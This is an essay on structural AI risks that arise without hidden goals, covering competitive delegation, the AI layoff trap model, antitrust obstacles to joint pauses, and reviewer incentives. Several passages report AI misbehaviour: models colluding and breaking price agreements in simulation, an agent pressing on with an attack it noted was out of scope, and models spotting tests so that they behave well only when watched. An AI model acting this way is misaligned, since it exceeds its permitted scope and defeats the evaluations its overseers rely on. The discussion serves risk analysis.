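# Structural AI risks that need no hidden goals in any system

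## What does it mean for an AI risk to need no hidden goals?

Structural risks from artificial intelligence come from the way the technology changes people's incentives and their relations with one another. They require no malfunction, malicious user, or hidden goal, meaning an aim that a system pursues without its developers or operators knowing. In the best-known arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, by contrast, a system works toward something its makers never intended and cannot see.

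Suppose two firms sell the same product at $10 a unit, and each unit costs them $6 to make. Each board has an AI manager set the price and tells it only to stay cheaper than the other firm while still covering costs. The first manager cuts its price by ten cents, the second goes ten cents lower, and after forty cuts the price has reached $6 and neither firm makes a profit. Neither board wanted this result, but both managers did exactly what they were told, and anyone who read their goals would have found only the boards' instructions.

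Something close to this has happened in simulation. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had three AI models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. An earlier contest between AI-run machines at a single location also led to price wars, and Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude formed a cartel in that contest. The fit is imperfect because a board might well object to a manager that breaks its word, while the two managers above never lie to anyone. Their price war is also minor, and customers gain from it. The worry is the same pattern at higher stakes, for instance where competition leads rivals to cut the time their staff spend checking a system's decisions.

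### The argument from opacity

The more familiar case for alarm has four steps.

1. Training shapes behaviour. Developers do not write goals into a modern AI system; they reward outputs they like and adjust the system until it produces more of them.
2. Nobody can read the system's goals off the result.
3. A capable system may therefore be pursuing something other than what its developers had in mind.
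4. If so, it may act against them, because people who can interfere with a system are an obstacle to almost any goal they would not have approved.

Good evidence supports the first step. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of an expert assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the reward is a poor proxy for what the developer wants. In one study, researchers trained an AI system on ratings of its summaries by people who were short of time. The summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and some included invented quotations. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for picking up a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and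 went to the old spot.

The coin example also explains the second step. An agent seeking the coin and one seeking the location behave identically until somebody moves the coin, so an observer cannot tell them apart in training. A system that can recognise a test is even harder to assess, since it may behave well only while it is being watched. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the same assessment, report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

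The fourth step is the most contested. Intuitively, a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Mathematical models support this intuition for a wide range of goals. But some of the main models assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any possible way, which the first edition calls wrong, and they rely on a notion of an AI system's "goals" that researchers do not yet understand well. There is now also evidence beyond theory. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by the AI evaluator METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. One of the agents noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued, reasoning that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers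 were doing the same.

All the later steps depend on step two. If developers could see that an agent was pursuing the location rather than the coin, they would retrain it before using it for anything important.

### Supposing that people can read the goals

Suppose, then, that step two is false. People can read every system's goals, and each system's principal has read and approved them. Present methods fall well short of this, but the assumption lets us separate the dangers that better inspection would remove from those that would remain.

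*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. The definition also applies to a machine if "desired" means only that the machine's behaviour steers toward that state. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts. A system is aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. Goal verification means reliably determining what a system is trying to achieve by inspecting its internals, training or behaviour.

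Two of these terms, "principal" and "aligned", are less clear in practice than they look. A system often has several principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the organisation that deploys the system, the operator and the end user, and their interests may conflict. In the pricing case, the principal is the board, not the company that built the underlying model. "Aligned" is even less clear, because many writers use it more broadly than this section does. In the *International AI Safety Report*, misalignment can mean conflict with the intentions of developers or users, or with those of particular communities or society as a whole. On the broadest reading, the two pricing managers are misaligned if society dislikes the results they produce, and a harmful system with no hidden goals is a contradiction in terms.

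Großmann gives a good reason to resist the wide reading. If a bad outcome is itself proof of misalignment, then misalignment explains every failure and nobody can test the claim. An AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000 would have been doing what people wanted by any standard available then. If Transformers went on to do grave harm, a test by consequences would relabel that system as misaligned decades later. Negligence law avoids this by judging an act on what was knowable at the time, and the same rule is sensible here. We should first settle what the principal wants, then ask whether the system is trying to do it.

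Under these definitions, supposing that no system has hidden goals leaves four things open. One is competence, since a system can have an approved goal and be bad at reaching it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call such failures mistakes. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary engineering practices such as testing and staged deployment work well against errors that nobody is trying to hide. Their expectation seems right when each system is considered on its own.

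Another is unforeseen consequences, because a principal who approves a goal does not approve everything that follows from it. Großmann imagines a drug company that asks an AI system to optimise a protein interaction for a therapy. As far as anyone knows, the request is harmless. Then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes useful to someone who wants to do harm.

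The supposition also does not require third parties to approve of the system's goals, only the principal. A criminal can read a system's goals and approve of them. A law-abiding principal can approve a goal whose harms fall mostly on other people, which economists call an externality. Großmann takes an everyday example from earlier work, about public offices that accept comments, applications or filings. Anyone could always have sent in hundreds of them, but it took too much time to be worth doing. Once an AI system lets people do this in almost no time, each sender gets what they asked for, but the office receives more than it can handle.

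The remaining question is what many systems do together. Großmann says that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a guarantee about each part does not carry over to the whole. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested something like this on 12 tasks, in which AI systems acted either as a consultancy proposing business solutions or as a team building software. Teams of agents met the business goals better than single agents did but followed their ethical specifications less well. The transcripts suggest this was because agents working on a narrow piece of a problem dropped constraints that applied to the whole. But they also show aligned agents failing to correct misaligned ones, so some agents were individually at fault, and Großmann concedes that no study of this kind has established that its agents were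 perfectly aligned to begin with. The result is a warning about testing agents one by one, but it does not yet show approved systems going wrong together. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes a cleaner, though hypothetical, case in which a population of agents, none of which would spread misinformation independently, still generates a cascade that amplifies a false belief.

### Accident, misuse and structure

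The idea that technology can do harm while it works as intended and nobody abuses it is much older than AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) brought it into the AI debate in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time divided risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, and accidents, where systems behave in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that analysts using either category look only at the last link in a causal chain and ask which person or machine should have acted differently. Often, a different action at that point would have made little difference. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

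Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that an army had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. According to one prominent account, this helped turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but none argue that the trains malfunctioned.

AI can change the situations in which people make decisions, and those situations can change what people do with AI. For example, if better data processing lets one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state may fear losing its ability to strike back and so have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. The influence ran the other way when an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected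 the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside its competitors and felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The problem lay in the engineers' incentives, so examining the car's goals would not have revealed it.

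Giving a system readable and approved goals prevents accidents caused by pursuing the wrong thing, but not those caused by incompetence. It doesn't prevent misuse, since a malicious principal approves of malicious goals, and it doesn't reduce structural pressure. Shah and colleagues define structural harms as those that would not have been prevented by "simply" changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. They leave these harms out of their plan because they are "a much bigger category" than the others and often need a separate remedy for each risk, as well as new norms or institutions that a single developer cannot supply.

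The definition is harder to apply than it sounds, because whether a harm counts as structural depends on how many parties there are and how large a sacrifice one can fairly expect of any of them. In the pricing case, one board could have ended the price war by telling its manager to stop cutting prices, but it would then have lost its customers to the other firm. In a market of fifty such firms, a board that did this would have lost its customers just the same, and the price war would have continued.

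In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author point out that Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered a perspective rather than a list of risks. One can look for structural causes behind any risk, including accidents and misuse (the Uber crash was partly carelessness), so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In a later comment, one of the two critics went further and called the abstraction mostly confusing, because things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, usually in combination, and it is unclear what it would mean for a disaster to be "mostly" one of them.

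Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that calling a foreseeable disaster an accident lets the people who built the system off too lightly, and that "structural" is often more accurate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that calling a disaster "structural" excuses people more, because it suggests that nobody in particular was at fault, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, defended the accident–misuse distinction, arguing that newcomers tend to assume an AI catastrophe must be somebody's plan and need a word for the kind that nobody planned.

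These are sound objections to classifying every disaster as either structural or not. They matter less for the narrower question of whether a scenario could still happen if every principal had read and approved its system's goals. We can ask this about any scenario without first agreeing on what "structural" means.

### Losing control without a struggle

Much of the debate about advanced AI concerns loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report* defines as a situation where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The first edition distinguishes an active form from a passive one. The argument from opacity leads to the active form, in which systems undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or by making themselves hard to shut down.

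In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and then fail to oversee them properly, without any system having to resist oversight. The decisions may be too fast, too complex or too opaque for anyone to oversee properly, or people may be able to oversee them but stop because they trust the system and nobody requires them to check. Competition can push firms and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose.

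Researchers have paid far less attention to the passive form. The first edition noted how little research there was on it, then discussed only the active form. Bengio and colleagues set it aside in a footnote that refers readers to their discussion of human autonomy, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also covers only active cases. An exception is *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), which models an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or check. It proves that if their incentives are tied together in the right way, an agent that gains by acting more independently cannot leave the human worse off. This result is useful for designing a single system, but the model contains only one agent and one overseer, so it leaves out the rival firm that puts a developer at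 a disadvantage for taking time to check.

The first edition defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it. In many passive cases, someone could still halt any given system at any time. Chin and colleagues propose defining control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose that ability without any AI system gaining it. This definition suits the pricing case better, because either board could have switched off its manager at any moment, but neither could get the profits it wanted.

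Five mechanisms might produce such a loss, or other large harms, even if people had read and approved every system's goals. Competition can lead people to delegate decisions they would rather keep, because they would otherwise lose to rivals who delegate. People can check systems less as the systems become more reliable, since a person who never finds an error tends to stop looking. Many approved systems can fail at the same time if they share a model or a blind spot. Systems that each serve their own principals faithfully can interact to produce a result that nobody chose. People whose work is no longer needed can lose the influence it gave them over firms and governments, a slow process that researchers call gradual disempowerment.

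## Why would people give up control they would rather keep?

In competitive delegation, people hand decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose to rivals who do. This can happen even if no one involved thinks it is a good idea.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagined how this could end in disaster. Technology companies start selling software that studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their teams directly and even settle disputes between employees. It spreads through nearly every industry and up the hierarchy, sometimes as far as the chief executive, and firms that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated firms increasingly trade with one another, at first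 in sectors such as construction and utilities, forming a network that Critch calls the production web. Within a few years the web can run without any outside firm, and most of its human workers have retired on generous packages.

For a long time, goods are plentiful and cheap, so critics cannot show a court that consumers have been harmed. Regulators lose track of how the firms produce so much. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend too heavily on the production web to stop it. It keeps using up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen until nobody can survive.

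Critch tells the story three times, with the same ending each time. In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. Countries with looser rules then attract the firms and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. Critch calls this pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Anyone can lead, and a friend who stops to look in a shop window soon catches up.

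Shutting down one reckless company, or giving its AI better goals, leaves the other companies under the same competitive pressure, and one of them will take over the first company's business. Critch thinks such remedies are still worth having, but that people would also need to reduce the pressure itself.

The story does not fit well with the assumption that the systems' goals are readable and approved. Critch writes that the firms' true objectives are large, opaque networks of numbers left over from the software's early days, so it is hard to tell how much of the disaster comes from competition and how much from goals that nobody approved.

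### The automated chief executive

Critch later gave a cleaner example while answering critics of the story. A board appoints an AI chief executive and meets with it regularly to correct its course. The meetings work, but they are slow, and the company starts falling behind competitors whose chief executives don't wait for approval. So the board tells its chief executive to check in less often. Even if the chief executive warns that its decisions will drift further from what the board would have chosen, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement.

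The chief executive hides nothing. It does what the board asked and tells the board the downsides of the request. Critch does not assume that it is perfectly aligned, and its decisions match the board's wishes less closely as the meetings disappear, but this happens because the board chose speed.

Suppose that ten companies compete, and that each board's meetings catch errors worth $3 million a year. If one company drops its meetings while the others keep theirs, it wins $5 million of business by deciding faster and comes out $2 million ahead. If the others drop theirs, a company that keeps its meetings loses $5 million of business, while dropping them would lose it only $3 million to errors. Dropping the meetings is $2 million better in both cases. But once all ten have done it, none is faster than the rest, so no business changes hands and each company is $3 million worse off than before.

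If the meetings were worth $6 million to each board, all ten boards would keep them. Competition therefore removes only the control that is worth less to its owner than the business at stake. But a board counts mainly the errors that hurt its own company. An error that poisons a river or crashes somebody else's network may add little to the $3 million, in which case the board will give up meetings that everyone else badly needed it to hold.

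### A model in which everyone sees the cliff

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a similar problem with jobs mathematically. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff with AI removes some of the spending that all firms depend on. The paper shows why firms might not stop in time even if every one of them can see this coming.

Their model has N identical firms selling to the same market. Each firm decides what share of its tasks to automate, and each automated task costs one worker a job. Three other quantities matter:

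- s is the saving on each automated task, or the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- ℓ is the spending that the market loses for each automated task. It is smaller than the wage, because some laid-off workers find other income and because workers spend only part of their income in this market.
- k measures friction. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and a higher k means that the cost of fitting AI into the next task rises faster.

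Suppose the wage is 1 and the AI costs 0.3 per task, so s is 0.7. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income in this market. Each layoff then removes 0.7 of income and 0.35 of spending, so ℓ is 0.35. Suppose also that k is 1 and there are ten firms.

When a firm automates one more task, it saves s minus the friction, which is k times the share of tasks it has already automated. The market loses ℓ in spending, but the ten firms share the market equally, so this firm loses only ℓ/N, or 0.035. It keeps automating until the saving no longer covers the friction and its own part of the lost spending, which happens at a share of (s − ℓ/N)/k, or 66.5% of tasks in the example. If all ten firms chose a common rate to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole of ℓ and stop at (s − ℓ)/k, or 35%.

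The difference is expensive. At 35%, automation raises each firm's profit by about 0.061 of its original wage bill. At 66.5%, the gain is only about 0.012. Yet no firm can improve its position by stopping at 35% alone, as the model's profit equation shows when one firm's choice differs from the rest:

| Change in one firm's profit, as a share of its original wage bill | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
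|---|---|---|
| It automates 35% | +6.1% | −3.8% |
| It automates 66.5% | +11.1% | +1.2% |

A firm gains about 5% of its wage bill by automating more, whatever other firms do. If it holds back, it still loses the customers its rivals laid off, and it gives up savings that would have offset part of that loss.

More competition, which economists usually expect to discipline firms, makes this worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage it does. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of spending and stop after automating 35% of its tasks. Two firms would automate 52.5% of their tasks each. As the number of firms grows without limit, the rate approaches 70%, at which point automation has added nothing to anyone's profit.

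Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also derive a threshold, N\* = ℓ/s, the number of firms above which automation begins. In the example it is 0.5, so even a monopolist automates some work. The threshold matters more when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If the AI cost 0.8 instead of 0.3, the saving would be 0.2 and the threshold 1.75. A monopolist would then keep all its workers, while two firms would start laying them off. If there were also no friction, ten firms would automate everything, and each would end up poorer by 15% of its wage bill than if none had started. This is a pure prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by automating whatever the others do, but all of them do worse when everyone automates.

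Nobody in this model is deceived, because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that every firm can see how automation leads to lost income and lost spending. The AI has no aims of its own and does the task for less money. Even perfect knowledge of rivals' plans would not help, since 66.5% automation is each firm's best choice whatever those plans are, and a promise to hold back means little when breaking it is profitable. Reading every AI system's goals would therefore change nothing. Inspecting a rival's systems might help if it made an agreement enforceable, but the model includes no such agreement.

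### From jobs to control

The model concerns jobs and profits. As it stands, it does not describe a loss of control, because a firm can automate two thirds of its tasks and still have people make every important decision. A firm could also automate only the chief executive's job and give up most of its control while laying off almost nobody.

The firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model care only about profit. To turn it into a model of control, one would have to replace tasks with decisions and give the firm a reason to care who makes them. A board that values being in charge, or that expects its own people to catch costly errors, would count that against delegating and would delegate less.

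For the argument to carry over to control, one firm's delegation must also hurt the others. In the original, the harm comes through lost spending. For control, ℓ could stand for the harm that unsupervised decisions do to a whole industry, for instance when one company's automated trading or hacking incident scares away every firm's customers. The same algebra gives the same excess if a firm suffers only its share of that harm, but the excess mostly disappears if the harm falls mainly on the firm that caused it, because that firm already has good reason to be careful.

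One of the paper's extensions is closer to the case of Critch's boards. It assumes that AI produces more per task than a person does, so a firm that automates faster than its rivals also takes some of their sales. Every firm automates for this gain, but they all expand equally, so no firm's market share changes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place. They find that more productive AI widens the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly. Speed could have the same effect on boards that drop their meetings, which would make the trap harder to escape as AI improves.

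Control can also become harder to take back over time. A firm that regrets its layoffs can hire again, at some expense, but a board that has stayed out of its company's decisions for ten years may find that nobody still at the company knows how to make them.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The result depends on laid-off workers losing income. If they all found equally good jobs at once, ℓ would be zero, and competing firms would automate as much as was best for them jointly. If they found better-paid jobs, ℓ would be negative and firms would automate too little, since each would receive only part of the new spending it created. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. But they say the evidence to look for is falling profits alongside mass layoffs, on a scale that had not appeared when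 they wrote. They present the trap as a vulnerability and don't claim that the economy is already in it.

The model's measure of harm is more questionable. In its basic form, each firm makes the same number of goods however it staffs itself, so when spending falls, only prices change. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that owners and workers are both worse off than they would be under joint restraint, but they count profits and wages in money, which leaves out the benefit to buyers who kept their incomes and now pay less for the same goods. They concede a similar point about more productive AI. The model also has no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending drops. The incentive it identifies seems sound, but the size of the loss is much less certain.

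Falling wages do not solve the firms' problem either. They make workers cheaper, which reduces the reason to automate, but each firm still ignores most of the spending lost when it automates. Owners' spending helps, but even if owners spent half their profits in this market, the ten firms would still automate about 64% of their tasks.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that firms choose only once. Real firms compete year after year, and one that abandons restraint today can expect the others to follow. In the example, a firm that does so gains about 5% of its wage bill a year until the others react, then loses about 5% a year compared with continued restraint. A firm that discounts future profits at 10% a year would do better to hold back, even if its rivals took seven years to notice and respond. The result holds for any number of firms, provided they all eventually respond.

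Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer this objection by arguing that firms cannot easily observe how much their rivals have automated, that automation is costly to undo, and that defection gets harder to detect and punish as the number of firms grows. The example supports their point about detection. When one of ten firms defects, each of the others loses the equivalent of about 1% of its wage bill, which it could easily mistake for a slow year. With a thousand firms, the loss would be too small to notice, and it seems unlikely that all the others would abandon a profitable agreement to punish one firm. So the trap looks plausible for thousands of companies replacing their customer-support staff, but weaker for the handful of companies that build the most advanced AI, which watch one another closely and could in principle keep to a deal.

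### Which policies would change the choice?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies against a single standard, which is whether they bring the rate that firms choose into line with the rate that would be best for them jointly. Applying their formulas to the ten firms gives these results:

| Policy | Share firms automate | Best for them jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises recovered income from 30% to 60% | 68% | 50% |
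| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Nine of the ten firms agree to act as one | 38.5% (the tenth: 66.5%) | 35% |
| Tax of 0.315 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

Retraining narrows the gap because each layoff does less damage, even though firms automate slightly more than before. A basic income protects people who lose their work, but it is paid to everyone whether or not a firm automates, so it gives no firm a reason to automate less. A proportional tax on profits doesn't either, because the choice that earns the most before the tax also earns the most after it. Sharing profits with workers returns some money to the market, but most of the benefit goes to other firms, so no firm would share its profits voluntarily.

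An agreement to limit automation fails because every firm would like it to exist but would prefer to be the one that did not sign. If nine of ten firms acted as one, they would come very close to the best joint outcome, and each would gain about 5% of its wage bill. The tenth firm, which stayed out and automated freely, would gain about 10%.

Only the tax on automated tasks closes the gap completely. It charges each firm for the nine tenths of the lost spending that its rivals bear, so the firm faces the whole cost of its decision. The loss grows with the square of the gap, so even a tax of half the right size would recover three quarters of what the firms lose, if the revenue were returned to them. But the government would have to measure how much each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad.

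A tax is the only one of the six listed policies that can work, but the list omits a simple legal limit. If the firms really were identical, a law against automating more than 35% of tasks would produce the same result. A legal limit may be more practical than a tax when the concern is control. A tax inspector can use payroll records to count employees, but not to tell whether they still decide anything. A law can at least name the decisions that a person has to make.

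### Agreeing to slow down

People who build advanced AI have described something like the trap. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow it if that becomes necessary.

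Companies do sometimes hold back on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training after the Hugging Face hacking incident. Fortune (2026) reported that by September both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training to investigate such incidents, although both were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time. A company also sacrifices much less by pausing to investigate its own accident than by giving up a lead.

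In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. It saw little value in pausing alone, which would change who was in front and might let the least careful developers catch up. Earlier, in 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, had called on all developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no company paused.

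A joint pause may be illegal in the United States. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A promise among rivals not to develop or release new products closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

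The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to stop. If they all sign the same contract, the risk is high. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

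Felstead's main point is that the features that would make a pause hold would also prove an illegal agreement. Rivals would need firm commitments, notice of one another's test results, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating, and a plaintiff could use each of these as evidence. Safety might not be an adequate defence. When a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American antitrust law. Frontier AI may be different enough for a court to decide otherwise, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. In an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warned that fear of antitrust liability could also discourage milder cooperation, such as joint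 safety testing.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, which they say lowers the value of what subscribers pay for, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They cite the July statement as early evidence of coordination. Public expressions of support are far from a binding pact, so the case may well fail, but they were enough to prompt a lawsuit.

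Courts have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the rate that is "best for the firms jointly" is the one that earns them the most money together, and antitrust law exists largely to prevent competitors from agreeing on such things. Two boards that agreed to end a price war would also be escaping a trap, at their customers' expense. A good pause differs from a cartel because it benefits people outside the market, but a court concerned with competition is badly placed to weigh that benefit. The same problem arises in Critch's production web, where firms escape the law by keeping consumers happy.

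Governments could remove the antitrust obstacle. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman saw no need to wait for one. Felstead suggests clearer guidance from the competition authorities, but prefers a statute requiring developers to stop when their systems cross set thresholds, because firms that stop to comply with a law are not conspiring. A statute would also bind the firm that gains most by staying out of a voluntary agreement. It would not bind developers in other countries, however, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

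### Keeping people in military decisions

A military that waits for human approval may lose to an enemy that doesn't, so each side has reason to delegate to AI decisions that both would prefer to leave to people. States therefore have a strong reason to want an agreement about military AI, and antitrust law doesn't stop them from making one.

After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). His fuller remarks included a narrower rule, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Both versions rest on Bessent's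 account of the talks.

The agreement between the US and China to keep humans in charge of military AI is a start, and it matters that both governments see the problem. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither has explained how the understanding will work. Nobody has said which actions count as major, or how either side would find out if the other cheated. Two states that deal with each other for decades ought to be better at keeping a bargain than a thousand firms, because each can respond to the other's violations, but only if it discovers them in time. A missile looks the same in flight whether or not a person approved its launch, so a state might not learn that its rival had removed human approval until a war had begun.

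Even perfect compliance with a requirement for human involvement could preserve very little human control, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by AI still counts as involved in the decision.

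## Why does human checking fade as systems become more reliable?

Some reviewers have too little time to check a system's output, such as an officer given ten seconds to approve a target list. Others have plenty of time but stop checking because they almost never find anything wrong. This second problem gets worse as the system improves. Competition can add to the pressure, but reviewers can also stop checking in an organisation with no rivals.

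### The price of a careful reviewer

Imagine an insurer that uses an AI system to decide claims and employs people to review its decisions. A careful review costs the reviewer $1 in time and effort and catches any mistake. The insurer can't see how carefully anyone reads a file, but it eventually learns whether each decision was right, so it pays reviewers a bonus for each correct one.

If the system gets 10% of claims wrong, a reviewer who skips the check loses the bonus one time in ten. Checking takes $1 worth of effort, so it is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least $10. In general, if the effort of a check is worth e and the system errs with probability p, the bonus must be at least e/p. At an error rate of 0.1%, that is $1,000. The insurer also has to pay it on almost every claim, because almost every decision is correct whether or not anybody has read the file. With a $1,000 bonus,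 a reviewer who approves everything unread collects $999 per claim on average, the same amount a careful reviewer has left after subtracting the effort.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version, in which reviewers choose how much effort to put in and may miss some errors. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the pay needed still grows at least as fast as 1/p. Spot checks don't help, because an insurer that audits one claim in a hundred must pay a bonus a hundred times larger on each audited claim.

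The insurer will often decide that this is too expensive, even when the check itself is a bargain:

| System's error rate | Bonus needed per claim | A check is worth its $1 cost if a missed error costs more than | The insurer will pay the bonus only if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $10 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

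If a missed error costs $50,000 and the system errs 0.1% of the time, each check prevents $50 of losses on average and takes $1 of effort. But the insurer would have to pay $1,000 to get the check done, so it goes without one. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms in this position may delay adopting better AI, rely on it entirely and accept the occasional failure, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Earlier work by Susan Athey and colleagues, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, makes the similar point that giving an AI system too much authority can lead the people who work with it to put in less effort.

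### Can a better contract fix this?

The paradox assumes that the insurer can't fine reviewers. If it could fine them $1,000 for each missed error, a reviewer who skipped a check would lose $1 on average, and the insurer would need to pay only about $1 per claim to cover the effort of checking. Few people would sign such a contract, but the threat of losing a good job or a medical licence has much the same effect.

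Better-designed bonuses can also help. Yin and colleagues prove that even complicated accuracy-based pay rules become more expensive without limit as errors get rarer, although possibly much more slowly than 1/p. But their proof requires one fixed rule to work at every error rate, and an insurer that knows its system's error rate can adjust the rule to it. At an error rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 unread claims has a 37% chance of containing no errors. A bonus of about $1,600 for a perfect batch is then enough to make reading the whole batch worthwhile, at $1.60 per claim instead of $1,000. This works only if the insurer finds out about nearly every error. If it audits only ten claims in each batch, the bonus rises to just over $100,000.

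Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. Suppose the insurer swaps in a wrong decision on 5% of claims and pays $20 for each one the reviewer corrects. Every check now has a 5% chance of earning $20, so it is worth $1 on average, however rare real errors become. US airports already do something like this. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images to see how many they spot, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

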